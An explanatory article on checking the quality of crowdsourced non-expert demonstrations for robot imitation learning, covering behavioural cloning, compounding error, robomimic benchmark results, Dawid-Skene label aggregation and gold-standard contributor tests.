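# Quality control for non-expert demonstrations in imitation learning

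## What is a non-expert demonstration, and what harm can it do?

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a machine learns a task from recordings of people doing it. To get a robot arm to open a microwave oven, an engineer can have someone steer the arm through the motion a few dozen times and then fit a rule to the recorded motions, without programming the motion or designing a reward for it. Robot makers rely heavily on the method, but it is also used outside robotics. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) trained a program to steer a car in a racing game from a human player's actions.

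Imitation learning assumes that the recorded behaviour is worth copying. This is reasonable when the person controlling the robot also built it, but less so when the recordings come from tens of thousands of paid strangers, many of whom have never touched a robot. Quality control here means working out which recordings, which parts of them, or which people's recordings a developer should train on.

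### A microwave door, in symbols

Suppose the recording system stores a state, s, twenty times a second. The state consists of the arm's joint angles, the gripper's position, the camera pictures and perhaps the door's angle. With each state, the system stores the action, a, that the person commanded next, such as "move two millimetres left" or "close the gripper". The whole run, from the first state to the open door, is one demonstration, or trajectory. An eight-second demonstration yields 160 state-action pairs. A policy, written π(a|s), assigns a probability to each action the arm could take in a given state.

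Behavioural cloning is the plainest way to get a policy out of such recordings. It treats the N recorded pairs as a prediction exercise and adjusts π to make this loss as small as possible:

L(π) = −(1/N) Σ log π(aᵢ | sᵢ)

A pair adds about 0.11 to the sum if the policy gave probability 0.9 to what the person did, 0.69 if it gave 0.5, and 4.6 if it gave 0.01. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2026) uses the same objective with the sign reversed, and writes o, for observation, in place of s because cameras show only part of the state. For continuous commands such as distances, developers may instead minimise the squared gap between the predicted and recorded actions. *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues, 2021) gives this form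 for cloning. The two objectives are equivalent when π is a bell curve of fixed width around the predicted action.

No term in L depends on whether the door opened. A pair from a fumbled grasp has the same weight, 1/N, as one in which the fingers close properly on the handle.

### How small errors grow

A cloned policy can score well on this loss and still fail the door task. If it brings the gripper in a centimetre too low, which the demonstrator never did, the training data contain no example of a gripper under the handle, and the next prediction is little better than a guess. A bad prediction then moves the arm even further from the positions in the training data, a problem called compounding error.

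Ross and colleagues restate the classical bound on it. Let each step of a task cost between 0 and 1, let J(π) be the total cost that a policy should expect over T steps, and let π* be the demonstrator's own policy. Let ε be the rate at which the learned policy departs from the demonstrator's action, measured in the states that the demonstrator visited. Then

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

The bound grows with the square of T because the first mistake can come at any of T steps, with a probability of about ε at each, and can spoil up to T steps after it. This is a worst case, but in some problems the growth is in fact quadratic.

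In one sequence-prediction example, the program's last output becomes its next input. The expected number of mistakes over T steps, with error rate ε, is exactly T/2 − (1 − (1−2ε)^(T+1))/(4ε) + 1/2. With an error rate of one in a thousand, this gives 4.7 mistakes over 100 steps, against a bound of 10. If errors didn't affect later steps, the expected number would be 0.1. Over 200 steps the formula gives 17.7, so doubling the length of the task nearly quadruples the expected number of mistakes.

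Theorists usually take π* to be an expert's policy. If it is a non-expert's instead, every quantity on the right-hand side can get worse. J(π*) is the demonstrator's own cost, so a policy that copied a failing demonstrator perfectly would still fail. Demonstrators who do the same thing differently each time are harder to predict, which raises ε, and slow demonstrators increase T.

Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger, in which the partly trained policy runs, an expert provides the correct actions for the states it reaches, and these corrections are added to the training set. This requires an expert who is available during training, which a company that buys recordings from strangers doesn't have.

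Later theoretical results are more precise and, for robots, more discouraging. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved that for continuous actions the error can grow exponentially with T, even when the demonstrator is flawless and the physical system damps small disturbances. This result covers a simple class of smooth policies. For discrete actions, such as chess moves, they note that compounding is at most polynomial in T and that a suitable loss can remove it altogether in some situations. In their simulation of a deliberately hard continuous case, ordinary cloning eventually did worse than sending the system no commands at all. They also proved that plain cloning avoids the problem when the demonstrations cover the possible states widely enough. That theorem requires a demonstrator who strays and reliably steers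 back, so sloppy demonstrators, who stray but may not recover, do not necessarily meet its conditions.

According to Lazzati and colleagues, nearly every large effort to train a robot policy now uses action chunking, in which the policy predicts several actions from one observation and the robot carries out some or all of them before looking again. This reduces compounding error. Across 90 simulated manipulation tasks, they also found that the operator's action at a given moment was easiest to predict from what the cameras had shown ten steps earlier. Human demonstrators respond late, so even competent demonstrations don't fully fit the textbook model, in which the current action depends only on the current state.

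### Who supplies the demonstrations

A non-expert demonstrator lacks training in the task, in the control equipment, or in both. Someone can lack one kind of training but not the other. Nearly every adult can open a microwave, but very few can do it by steering a robot arm with a phone. Similarly, a cook who wears a camera on her forehead may cook very well but have trouble keeping her hands in the frame.

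Teleoperators, who control a robot from a distance, are the older source of demonstrations. Their equipment is expensive and the work is physically hard. Chen's *Take Ten-Thousand* reports a Beijing researcher's account of operators with fatigue and joint pain after hours of slow, repetitive motion. The newsletter Understanding AI describes other arrangements, including workers who wear gloves or exoskeletons that force them to move as a robot would. Casual volunteers are another group, and they include the newsletter's own reporter, who tried collecting robot data at a University of Pennsylvania laboratory. End users may also give demonstrations. For example, someone who buys a household robot may want to show it how their household loads the dishwasher.

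The recent growth has come from people who film themselves doing chores. In Los Angeles, the staffing firm Instawork pays $80 for two hours of footage and hands out head mounts at a café, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Why hundreds of people in L.A. are strapping cameras on their bodies*. *To train robots, AI companies are paying people in India to film* (Hadid, 2026) describes men and women across India doing similar work. Some people did not choose this work, and Valori's *Filmare i propri gesti per addestrare i robot, tra paghe minime* reports on a Guardian investigation of six Indian factories where workers wore cameras during their shifts and were not paid for footage that later went to technology companies.

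The volumes are large, though most of the figures come from the companies themselves:

- Yang, in *How filming your chores could train the android butlers of the future*, a CNN report from 2026, gives about 4,000 contributors in 71 countries for the data company Micro1, who send in more than 160,000 hours of video a month.
- Shift, a rival, pays over 35,000 people in 15 countries, according to Inc. Russia, which relays Business Insider. Customers of another supplier, Encord, used to order 1,000 hours of annotated recordings and now ask for 10,000 or 100,000.
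- The start-up Memories.ai claims more than a million hours in the first month of its trial and wants ten million by March 2027, as Shao (2026), in *In the Race for Robot Training Data*, reported.
- In China, the retailer JD.com plans to gather ten million hours within two years from as many as 600,000 people. 易 (2026), in *一小时10元，她把自己卖给机器人*, adds that Index, the paid platform of the American robot maker Figure, has taken in 37.5 million clips and reaches 112 countries.

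By comparison, the largest open dataset of robots (as opposed to people) performing tasks holds 3,500 hours, by Understanding AI's account.

Nobody can watch all this video. 조 (2026) reports in *피지컬 AI 학습비 낮출 '1인칭 영상' 가공 경쟁 본격화* that a single American customer of the video-analysis company TwelveLabs asks for at least 7.3 million hours of analysis a year. Watching that much video at normal speed would take 3,650 full-time reviewers, each working 2,000 hours a year.

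A chore video contains no robot commands, so strictly speaking it is not yet a demonstration. A developer has to reconstruct the hand movements and translate them to a robot's body, and the video shows little of the force and touch involved. Such video still helps. 易 reports that Nvidia used over 400,000 hours of it for its GR00T 2 model and saw progress across 72 tasks rise from 50% to 70%.

### What goes wrong

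Much of the material is unusable regardless of how well the person performed. The Los Angeles Times reported that a Pasadena couple lost payment for a cooking session because steam had covered the lens. Yang reports that Ravi Rajalingam, founder of the annotation company Objectways, told CNN that only about half of the footage his contractors submit is usable. This is one founder's estimate, with no breakdown by cause, and blocked lenses may account for more of the unusable footage than bad technique does.

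Recordings that do show the behaviour can have five kinds of defect: a failed task, clumsy execution, inconsistent strategy, unsafe conduct, and fabricated or malicious work.

The easiest non-expert demonstration to define is one that fails at the task, as when the gripper slips and the microwave stays shut. Mandlekar and colleagues built a small dataset to test how failures affect training. From each of 100 starting positions, an experienced operator picked up a drinks can twice, once putting it in the correct bin and once throwing it out of reach. A policy with memory, trained by behavioral cloning on all 200 demonstrations, succeeded in 70.0% of its attempts. When trained on 100 good demonstrations of the same task from a different set, it came close to perfect. The two demonstrations in each pair look alike until the can is in the gripper, and behavioral cloning does not favor the successful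 ending over the failed one.

Clumsy execution reaches the goal by a poor route. For example, a demonstrator might miss two grasps, hesitate for a long time, and hit the side of the oven before opening its door. A program that checks only the final state will accept this demonstration. Fatigue like that of Chen's teleoperators could plausibly make a careful person clumsy by the end of a shift, so the same contributor may give both clean and clumsy demonstrations.

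Demonstrators can use inconsistent strategies even when they all perform the task well. One may pull a handle from the left while another hooks it from above. A policy trained to minimise squared error will aim between the two and may miss the handle. On a two-arm task recorded by six different pairings of operators, Mandlekar and colleagues found that success fell by 58% in relative terms when they replaced a policy that could represent several alternative actions with one that always output a single action. Buyers also differ on what counts as inconsistent. The Los Angeles Times found that Instawork wants scripted movements, while a competitor, Sunain, encourages contributors to interrupt their cooking to turn off a running tap if they would do so at home.

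Unsafe conduct breaks a safety constraint, whether or not the task gets done. For example, a demonstrator might heat a bowl with a metal rim, or swing the robot's arm past a child's face while reaching for the handle. Both demonstrations count as good when judged by success rate, the usual measure. Mandlekar and colleagues evaluated policies mainly by success rate and left safety to future work, though they cited an earlier study in which crowd workers rated how safe a robot's motions looked.

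Fabricated or malicious work differs from the rest in intent. A contributor might resubmit an old clip under a new name, act out a task in front of an empty oven, or plant a behaviour that a buyer would never knowingly train on. Payment schemes give contributors at least a motive to pad their footage. On one Chinese platform that 易 describes, the base rate is 20 yuan per valid hour and equipment rent is 19 to 39 yuan a day, so the first hour or two of accepted footage each day only covers the rent. Testing contributors can catch some of this, but someone who means to deceive can behave well during a test.

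### Six operators and a square nut

The most useful measurements of the harm come from the multi-human part of robomimic, a benchmark that Mandlekar and colleagues released in 2021. Its policies are now old, but its design is still valuable because it records who made each demonstration and how skilled they were.

Six people used their smartphones to control simulated robot arms from tens to thousands of miles away. Two were experienced ("better"), two adequate ("okay") and two inexperienced ("worse"). For most tasks, each person gave 50 demonstrations, making 300 per task. The robomimic documentation lists all 300 as successful, so the remaining differences between the groups are largely in clumsiness and strategy.

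In the Square task, the arm has to pick up a square nut and fit it over a rod. The better pair of operators took 185 steps on average, the okay pair 265 and the worse pair 357. At the same per-step error, the T²ε term is nearly four times as large for the worse pair as for the better pair. Slower operators also carry more weight in training, because cloning pools individual state-action pairs. In an equal mix of demonstrations from the better and worse operators, about two thirds of the state-action pairs come from the worse ones.

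The table gives success rates on Square for plain cloning, which uses only the current state, and recurrent cloning, which uses a neural network with a memory of earlier steps.

| Training demonstrations | Number | Plain cloning | Recurrent cloning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worse pair | 100 | 22.0% | 39.3% |
| Okay pair | 100 | 27.3% | 45.3% |
| Better pair | 100 | 58.7% | 66.0% |
| Worse and okay | 200 | 28.7% | 55.3% |
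| Worse and better | 200 | 46.7% | 73.3% |
| Okay and better | 200 | 56.7% | 74.0% |
| All six operators | 300 | 52.7% | 78.0% |
| One separate proficient operator | 200 | 78.7% | 84.0% |

Demonstration quality makes a large difference even when the number of demonstrations is the same. With 100 demonstrations from each pair, the recurrent policy succeeded in 39.3% of attempts after copying the worse pair and 66.0% after copying the better pair, although all 200 demonstrations ended with the nut on the rod. The difference can be much smaller on an easier task. On the drinks can task, the success rates were 92.0% and 99.3%.

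A larger set of demonstrations can also train a better policy than a smaller set of higher quality. Training on all 300 demonstrations gave a 78.0% success rate, compared with 66.0% for the better pair's 100 alone, even though two thirds of the larger set came from weaker operators. Adding only the worse pair's demonstrations to the better pair's raised success to 73.3%, but this gain is less certain because results for the mixture varied by about six points over three training runs.

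Both lessons have limits. Training on the 200 demonstrations from one proficient operator gave a better result than training on all 300 from the mixed group (84.0% against 78.0%). Part of that advantage may come from consistency rather than skill, because one person's habits vary less than six people's, and the experiment cannot separate the two. Each skill group has only two people, so generalising from any one group is risky. The percentages are also optimistic, because each is the best result a training run reached at any checkpoint, and a developer working with a real robot could rarely test every checkpoint.

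Newer policies do better on the same mixed data. The leaderboard aggregator Wizwand's *Robotics Manipulation on Robomimic Square multi-human 2D image-based* lists 87% in May 2026 for a diffusion policy, which produces actions by gradually removing noise from a random start. The recurrent policy had reached 76.7% from camera images. The 87% is again from the best checkpoint, and the diffusion policy's average over the last five checkpoints is 76%.

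In the plain-cloning column, adding the worse pair's demonstrations to the better pair's lowered success from 58.7% to 46.7%, and training on all 300 demonstrations gave a lower success rate than training on the better pair's 100. Discarding the worse pair's demonstrations would have helped the policy without memory but hurt the one with it, which makes it hard to state a simple rule about bad data.

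## Why do checks designed for labels not carry over to behaviour?

The robomimic researchers knew which of their six operators had experience, but a company that buys recordings from thousands of strangers does not, and it seldom has correct answers to check their work against. People who build labelled datasets faced this problem long before robot makers did. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues, 2024) reports that ImageNet, an image dataset, contains about 14 million annotations from about 25,000 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Dataset builders usually check such work by asking several people the same question.

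### Voting on a label

Suppose a developer wants to know which of her photographs of microwave ovens show an open door. She sends each photograph to three annotators, who answer yes or no without seeing one another's answers, and she keeps the majority's answer. If each annotator is right 80% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, the majority is right 90% of the time with three annotators and 94% with five.

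Ibrahim and colleagues point out that voting assumes all annotators are equally reliable and their answers are statistically independent. If three annotators have accuracies of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, the majority is right only 79% of the time, so the developer would do better to use only the best annotator's answers. And if two annotators learned the task from the same misleading example, they will make the same mistakes, so the second one's vote adds little.

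High agreement between annotators doesn't show that their labels are correct. *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (Passonneau and Carpenter, 2014) points out that agreement counts shared mistakes as successes. Two annotators who are each right 80% of the time on a yes-or-no question will agree on the wrong answer in 4% of cases if their errors are independent, and two who always give the wrong answer agree perfectly. An agreement score also doesn't show which of two disagreeing annotators is more accurate.

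### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) shows how to estimate each person's error rates when nobody knows the right answers. In its medical example, several doctors take a patient's history and their records differ.

The model assigns each item n a true class that nobody observes, such as "open" or "closed". Each class k has a frequency, d(k), its share of all items. Each annotator m has a table of error rates, Aₘ, whose entry Aₘ(j, k) is the probability that she answers j when the truth is k. A perfect annotator's table has ones on the diagonal and zeros everywhere else. The model assumes that once the true class is fixed, the annotators' answers are independent. It also assumes that an annotator's behaviour stays constant and depends on an item only through its true class, as *Detecting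 adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) notes.

If the developer knew the tables, she could get the probability of each class from Bayes' rule. Take the three annotators with accuracies of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, and suppose that each is equally accurate on open and closed doors and that half the doors are open. The two weaker annotators say yes and the strongest says no. The odds that the door is open are

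(0.6/0.4) × (0.6/0.4) × (0.1/0.9) = 0.25

which is a probability of 0.2. The majority said yes, but the answer is probably no. Each yes from a weak annotator multiplies the odds by 1.5, while the strong annotator's no divides them by 9, so it would take six weak annotators to outweigh her. Someone who answers at random multiplies the odds by 1 and has no effect. Someone who is wrong 90% of the time is as useful as someone who is right 90% of the time, provided that the developer knows it.

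She doesn't know the tables. Dawid and Skene's procedure, expectation-maximisation (EM), starts from a rough guess, such as the majority vote, and then alternates between two steps.

The expectation step treats the current tables as correct and works out how likely each class is for each item:

qₙ(k) ∝ d(k) × Πₘ Aₘ(m's answer to item n, k)

The product runs over the annotators who labelled the item, and the results are scaled to add up to 1.

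The maximisation step treats these probabilities as correct and recounts everyone's errors:

Aₘ(j, k) = (sum of qₙ(k) over items that m labelled j) / (sum of qₙ(k) over all items that m labelled)

The new d(k) is the average of qₙ(k) over all items. An uncertain item counts fractionally, so if a door is open with probability 0.2, an annotator's answer of "open" counts as 0.2 of a correct answer and 0.8 of a wrong one.

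A small example shows how this method, which Dawid and Skene called "slow but sure", finds the strong annotator. Ana, Bo and Cleo each label the same 100 photographs. They all agree on 34. Cleo disagrees with the other two on 24, Bo on another 24, and Ana on 18. Ana is therefore with the majority 82 times, and Bo and Cleo 76 times each, so the first estimates of their accuracies are 0.82, 0.76 and 0.76. From these, the expectation step gives the majority's answer a probability of 69% on the 18 photographs where Bo and Cleo outvote Ana. The maximisation step then lowers the estimates to 0.78 for Ana and 0.70 for the others. In the next rounds the probability on those 18 photographs falls to 59%, 55%, 52% and 50.5%. In the sixth round it drops to 49%, so Ana's answer becomes the more probable one. After many more rounds the estimates settle at 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, and the probability at 20%, as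 in the calculation above.

The method estimates each annotator's accuracy from the pattern of agreement between them. Bo and Cleo each agree with Ana on 58 photographs but with each other on only 52, barely more than they would by chance. Ibrahim and colleagues explain that at least three annotators must label enough of the same items for their answers to determine the tables. Even then, accuracies of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.4 would fit Ana, Bo and Cleo's answers equally well if every true class were reversed, so the developer has to assume that her annotators are right more often than wrong, or supply a few known answers. EM can also stop at a solution that is the best only among nearby ones, so the starting guess matters.

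The method does improve on voting. Ibrahim and colleagues give these error rates for three two-class datasets that Mechanical Turk workers labelled:

| Dataset | Items | Annotators | Majority vote | Dawid-Skene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text retrieval (TREC) | 19,033 | 762 | 34.85% | 30.02% |
| Bluebird | 108 | 39 | 21.29% | 12.03% |
| Textual entailment (RTE) | 800 | 164 | 10.31% | 7.25% |

The gains vary, and some other statistical methods did worse than voting. One of them got 52% of the text retrieval items wrong. But the 1979 model is still a standard choice, and it can also be applied to labels from machines. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) used it to combine the labels of two language models, with 400 human annotations to anchor the estimates.

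### Difficulty and kinds of skill

Later models relax the assumption that an annotator's accuracy is the same on every item. In GLAD (Whitehill and colleagues, 2009), each item has a difficulty and each annotator an ability, so a mistake on a blurred photograph lowers an annotator's estimated ability less than a mistake on a sharp one. Raykar and colleagues (2010) train a classifier while estimating the annotators' accuracies, so the content of the photograph counts as evidence along with the answers. According to *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (Beliaev, Shih and colleagues, 2022), Welinder and colleagues (2010) describe annotators and tasks with several numbers each, for difficulty, competence, expertise and bias, so a bird-watcher could score well on ducks and badly on finches.

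The independence assumption can also be relaxed. Ibrahim and colleagues describe models that group annotators with similar habits before weighing their answers, and others for sequences, such as the words in a sentence, where each true label depends on the one before.

All of these still need the arrangement of the microwave photographs, in which a fixed item has one true answer and several people give theirs. Beliaev and colleagues, who started from Welinder's model in their work on imitation learning, list three obstacles to treating each state as an item and the demonstrator's action as its label: demonstrators may not visit the same states, the states are linked by the dynamics of the task, and the best policy may spread its probability over several actions.

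### One vote per state

The 300 demonstrations of robomimic's Square task contain about 80,000 state-action pairs. Joint angles and positions vary continuously, so hardly any two pairs will share exactly the same state. Six people worked on the task, but nearly every state has an action from only one of them. Ana, Bo and Cleo's accuracies came entirely from comparing their answers to the same photographs, and these demonstrations contain almost no actions by different people in the same state to compare.

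Starting all demonstrators from the same position makes their actions comparable only briefly. After a second or so, one demonstrator's gripper is to the left of the handle and another's is above it, so their next actions are no longer responses to the same situation. Chess has the same problem in a milder form. Every game starts from the same position and popular openings recur, but most games soon reach positions that few other players in the dataset have faced.

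A developer could group similar states and compare the actions within each group. Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) do roughly this in *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning* to count the distinct strategies in a dataset. The grouping requires a rule for which states count as similar, and small distances can matter. A gripper one centimetre above the handle should move down, while one the same distance below it should move up. If the developer puts both states in one group, two competent demonstrators appear to contradict each other. Datres and colleagues leave image-only datasets, which would include chore videos, to future work.

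Another possible check is to freeze a state and ask five people for the right action, much as DAgger asks an expert. This is harder than labelling, because very few people could tell from a photograph how many millimetres a robot's wrist should move next, while most can tell whether a door is open.

### Each action changes the next question

Labelling one photograph incorrectly doesn't change the next photograph, but a demonstrator who knocks a bowl across the counter changes every state that follows and now has to reach around the bowl.

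Skill is hard to separate from difficulty in demonstrations because demonstrators' own actions affect which states they reach. Clumsy demonstrators spend more time in awkward states, which careful demonstrators rarely reach. In labelling, a model like GLAD can be used to distinguish a hard item from a weak annotator because strong annotators label the hard items too. But a demonstration dataset may contain no recording of a strong demonstrator dealing with a bowl wedged behind the oven door.

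An earlier mistake can also make good actions look odd. Suppose a demonstrator misses the handle, backs away, lines up again and opens the door. Only the first few actions were mistakes. The retreat was correct given the gripper's position, but a check that compares it with what other people did at the same point in the task will flag it because nobody else was moving backwards. Such recoveries are worth keeping because they can limit compounding error.

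The steps of a demonstration are also weak evidence of how reliable a person is, since one slip can affect a hundred of them. An average Square demonstration by a "worse" operator has 357 steps, and a reliability model that treats them as independent answers will greatly underestimate the uncertainty in its estimate.

The sequence models for labels don't remove the difficulty. They let each true label depend on the previous one, as a noun often follows an adjective. On a task of finding names in text, Ibrahim and colleagues report that such a model scored 0.72 on F1, a measure that combines missed names and false alarms, against 0.71 for plain Dawid-Skene and 0.68 for voting. But the annotators all read the same text, and their answers didn't change it.

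A demonstrator's behaviour changes with practice and fatigue, but the Dawid-Skene model requires it to be constant. The first and last recordings a demonstrator makes in a shift can differ a good deal in quality.

### Two routes around an obstacle

Suppose a box stands between a robot and its goal. The robot can pass on the left or the right, and both routes are equally short and safe. The sideways part of the action is −1 for left and +1 for right, and any value between −0.5 and +0.5 makes the robot hit the box. Half the demonstrators go left and half go right.

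Suppose half the demonstrations steer left around a box (−1) and half steer right (+1), and a policy outputs one action to minimise squared error. If it outputs −1, it is exactly right for half the demonstrations and off by 2 for the other half, so its average squared error is 2. If it outputs 0, it is off by 1 every time, so the average is 1. The policy therefore minimises its error by driving straight into the box, which no demonstrator did. Even if 60% of the demonstrations go right, the best output is +0.2, which still causes a collision.

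*Manipulate by Seeing*, a 2023 robotics paper, describes an experiment almost exactly like this. A robot had to push a block past an obstacle to a target, and it was trained on 100 demonstrations, half passing the obstacle on the left and half on the right. Behavioural cloning learned to push the block forward into the obstacle.

Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test in *Learning Navigation from Multimodal Demonstrations with Geometric Candidate Modes*. They trained policies for a walking robot on about 10,000 routes through fields of obstacles. A planning program that could see the whole map supplied the routes, so human error can't explain the failures. Cloning reached the goal in 42.8% of test cases with familiar numbers of obstacles and collided in 56.0%. On new layouts with other numbers of obstacles, it reached the goal in 20.0% of cases and collided in the rest. Its motion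 was perfectly smooth, as expected from a policy that averages, but Peng and colleagues say they have not proved that averaging caused each collision.

Datres and colleagues found that a policy outputting a single action never succeeded on four simulated navigation tasks with several valid routes, or on a real surgical robot that could grasp a piece of tissue in two ways. On the same robot, a policy that had settled on one of the two grasps succeeded 85% of the time. So a policy can do well without learning every valid strategy, as long as it doesn't blend them.

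Majority voting would avoid the collision because it picks one side, but it can score a competent contributor as inaccurate for using a less common strategy, which is a worse problem for quality control. Suppose that Ana always goes left and Bo and Cleo always go right. The majority goes right at every state, so a vote-based estimate puts Ana's accuracy at zero, although she has never touched the box. Dawid and Skene's model would also score a minority strategy as error, because it allows only one true class per item. A developer who then dropped the contributor with the lowest score would remove Ana despite her competence.

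Labels sometimes have more than one defensible answer too, for example in medical diagnosis, sentiment and artistic judgement (Ibrahim and colleagues). How common the problem is in behaviour depends on the task. Datres and colleagues estimated that five widely used robot simulation benchmarks averaged between 1.0 and 1.2 distinct strategies per state, and the policy with a single output did about as well as more elaborate ones. For the tissue task, the estimate was 1.5 when they looked 10 steps ahead and 2.3 at 30 steps. Crowdsourced recordings probably contain more variety than the standard benchmarks, since thousands of people working in their own kitchens have had no chance to settle on one method.

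The estimate rises as one looks further ahead, which points to another difficulty. Two demonstrators may take the same action now and diverge later, so a single action often doesn't reveal which strategy it belongs to. In Peng and colleagues' data, routes that later passed an obstacle on different sides had overlapping actions at the moment they examined. Two policies designed to represent several possible actions still collided in 55% to 81% of trials, perhaps because they kept switching between routes. Peng and colleagues instead labelled each state by the robot's motion over the next two seconds and the obstacles' positions. Their policy chooses a route first and then an action, and it succeeded in more than 95% of cases. Any check that compares demonstrators likewise has to compare stretches of behaviour instead of single actions.

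### Late effects and mixed recordings

When an annotator mislabels a photograph, the mistake is confined to that label, but a mistake in a demonstration can take effect much later. For example, if someone takes a bowl out of the microwave with her fingers too near the rim, the bowl may tip and spill five seconds later. At twenty state-action pairs a second, a hundred pairs separate the bad grip from the spill. The actions just before the spill appear to be at fault, even though they may have been as good as anyone could manage with that grip.

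Judging a recording as a whole saves the developer from having to find the mistake, but it doesn't separate the good pairs from the bad. Of the 160 pairs in an eight-second demonstration, perhaps 120 are good and 40 are bad. If the developer accepts the recording, the policy learns from the 40 bad pairs, and if she rejects it, she loses the 120 good ones. In the deliberately failed can demonstrations that Mandlekar and colleagues recorded, the grasp was worth copying and only the throw was bad.

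A demonstrator's skill also varies, both between tasks and within them. Beliaev and colleagues give the example of one demonstrator who is good at washing dishes and another who is good at vacuuming. Averaging their scores over both tasks would give them about the same rating and hide which task each could teach. Within one task, a contributor may reach for the handle confidently and then struggle with the latch.

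### What still works

Some methods for checking labels also work for demonstrations, and the most useful part to keep is the record of who made each one. Beliaev and colleagues give the example of a developer with a large collection of chess games. She may not know how strong the players are, but she knows which games each of them played and can look for the players whose moves deserve more weight. Their model also uses contributors' identities, but it replaces the table of error rates with a level of expertise that can change from state to state. A dataset loses this information if its collector removes contributor names or if one person works under several accounts.

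Knowing who made each recording is useful because contributors tend to send in many, which makes it possible to estimate each person's success rate. Steps within a recording are not independent, but separate attempts at a task are much closer to independent if someone resets the scene in between. If a contributor opens the door in 40 of 50 attempts, her estimated success rate is 80%, with a 95% interval of about 69% to 91%. That separates her from someone who succeeds half the time, but not from someone who succeeds in 85% of attempts. The estimate doesn't require other contributors to visit the same states.

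It does need a way to tell whether an attempt succeeded, but that is often easier than telling whether a label is correct. The developer hired annotators because no program could reliably tell an open door from a closed one in a photograph. Peng and colleagues scored their robot policies with three rules: a run succeeds if the robot gets within 15 centimetres of the goal, fails if the robot's centre comes within 20 centimetres of an obstacle, and times out after 200 steps. Rules like these could score a person's demonstration just as well. They accept both the left route and the right route, so Ana would get full marks.

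Such rules are easy to write for a simulator, which stores the position of every object, but much harder to write for a real kitchen the developer has never seen. They also accept clumsy demonstrations that reach the goal. Still, a developer who chooses the starting position and the goal can give every new contributor the same task with a known correct outcome, the behavioural equivalent of a labelling company's gold-standard test.

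## How can contributors be tested?

Labelling companies test workers with gold-standard questions, meaning questions whose answers the company already knows. *A Survey on Task Assignment in Crowdsourcing* (2021) describes two uses for them. A company can give newcomers an entry test made up only of these questions and let them start paid work once they pass. It can also hide the questions among ordinary ones, so that workers don't know which answers it will check.

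*Swift Linked Data Miner* (2017), a project that used online workers to judge statements about a dataset, describes a strict form of the hidden test. Each set of questions contains one with a known answer, and a worker who gets it wrong loses the pay for the whole set. The recommended share of test questions is 10% to 20%. The correct answer is yes for some and no for others, so that a worker can't pass by always choosing yes. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) cites a rule of thumb that requires a smaller share on long jobs. The number of test questions is the square root of the number of labels a worker provides, so someone who labels 400 photographs gets 20.

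Hidden tests work better when workers can't recognise them. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) had 90 paid annotators choose the better of two written responses. Some test questions were easy to recognise because they contained an instruction such as "Please select the first option". Others looked like the rest of the job but had an answer that hardly anyone would dispute. The disguised questions separated accurate from inaccurate annotators more clearly. Liu and colleagues recommend using a few tens of such questions, or up to a hundred.

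A company can also check workers' consistency without knowing the correct answers. *Telepresence Video Quality Assessment* (2022), which had workers rate video-call recordings, put five clips with known ratings in the first half of each session and five repeated clips in the second half. A worker who gives the same clip two very different ratings is probably not paying attention.

### Replacing the answer key

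*On the state of reporting in crowdsourcing experiments* (2021) notes that test questions with known answers may not suit open-ended jobs such as writing, where someone has to check the results by hand afterwards. For demonstrations, a developer can instead test contributors on a task with a fixed start and a fixed goal.

She puts the gripper, the oven and the bowl in the same places for every newcomer, and a success checker measures the door's final angle. This tests whether a person can do the task with this equipment, but not how cleanly or safely they do it. She can also measure consistency, much as the repeated clips do, by having the same person repeat the task several times from the same starting setup.

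A contributor's test score depends on the equipment as well as the person. In *RoboCade* (Mirchandani, Tang and colleagues, 2025), 18 novices controlled a distant robot arm through two interfaces. One showed plain camera views, and the other added game elements such as a progress bar and a highlight around the gripper when it held something. The same people, with the same hand controller, completed 69.7% of tasks on the plain interface and 77.1% on the other. A developer who changes the interface therefore can't compare new test scores with old ones.

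To catch clumsiness, she can compare a newcomer's recording with reference recordings by her own operators. Duration alone is informative, as the slower operators on robomimic's Square task showed. But she may penalise people for being different. In *RoboCrowd*, a field experiment with a two-armed robot, Mirchandani, Yuan and colleagues (2024) gave their lowest grade for task work to anyone who completed a task very differently from the experts, for example with the opposite arm. A left-handed volunteer could do the task well and still get that grade. In *OpenCUA*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) reduce this problem in a benchmark for software that operates computers by listing several acceptable actions for each step, but somebody has to think of them all in advance.

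Experts can also watch a sample of each contributor's work and grade it. They can notice a near-collision or a lucky grasp that a success checker would miss. The RoboCrowd graders marked each stretch of a recording separately:

| Grade | What the person was doing |
|---|---|
| 3 | Smooth motion, at most two retries |
| 2 | Up to four retries on any part of the task, or a slight error such as taking two sweets |
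| 1 | More retries, an object dropped on the table, or an unusual method |
| 0 | Free play unrelated to the task |

Grading each part of a recording separately lets a developer keep a good grasp from a recording that ends badly, but it takes time, and experts disagree. In *OSReward* (2026), three people independently judged whether a computer task had succeeded. Even on this question, which seems easiest to grade, they all agreed on 75% of the recordings. A later review of 373 difficult cases found that 18 had the wrong label.

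A cheaper test doesn't require a robot. The developer shows a contributor recorded clips, some with a known mistake, and asks them to locate any mistakes. This checks whether the contributor understands the instructions and can recognise a good demonstration, but not whether they can give one.

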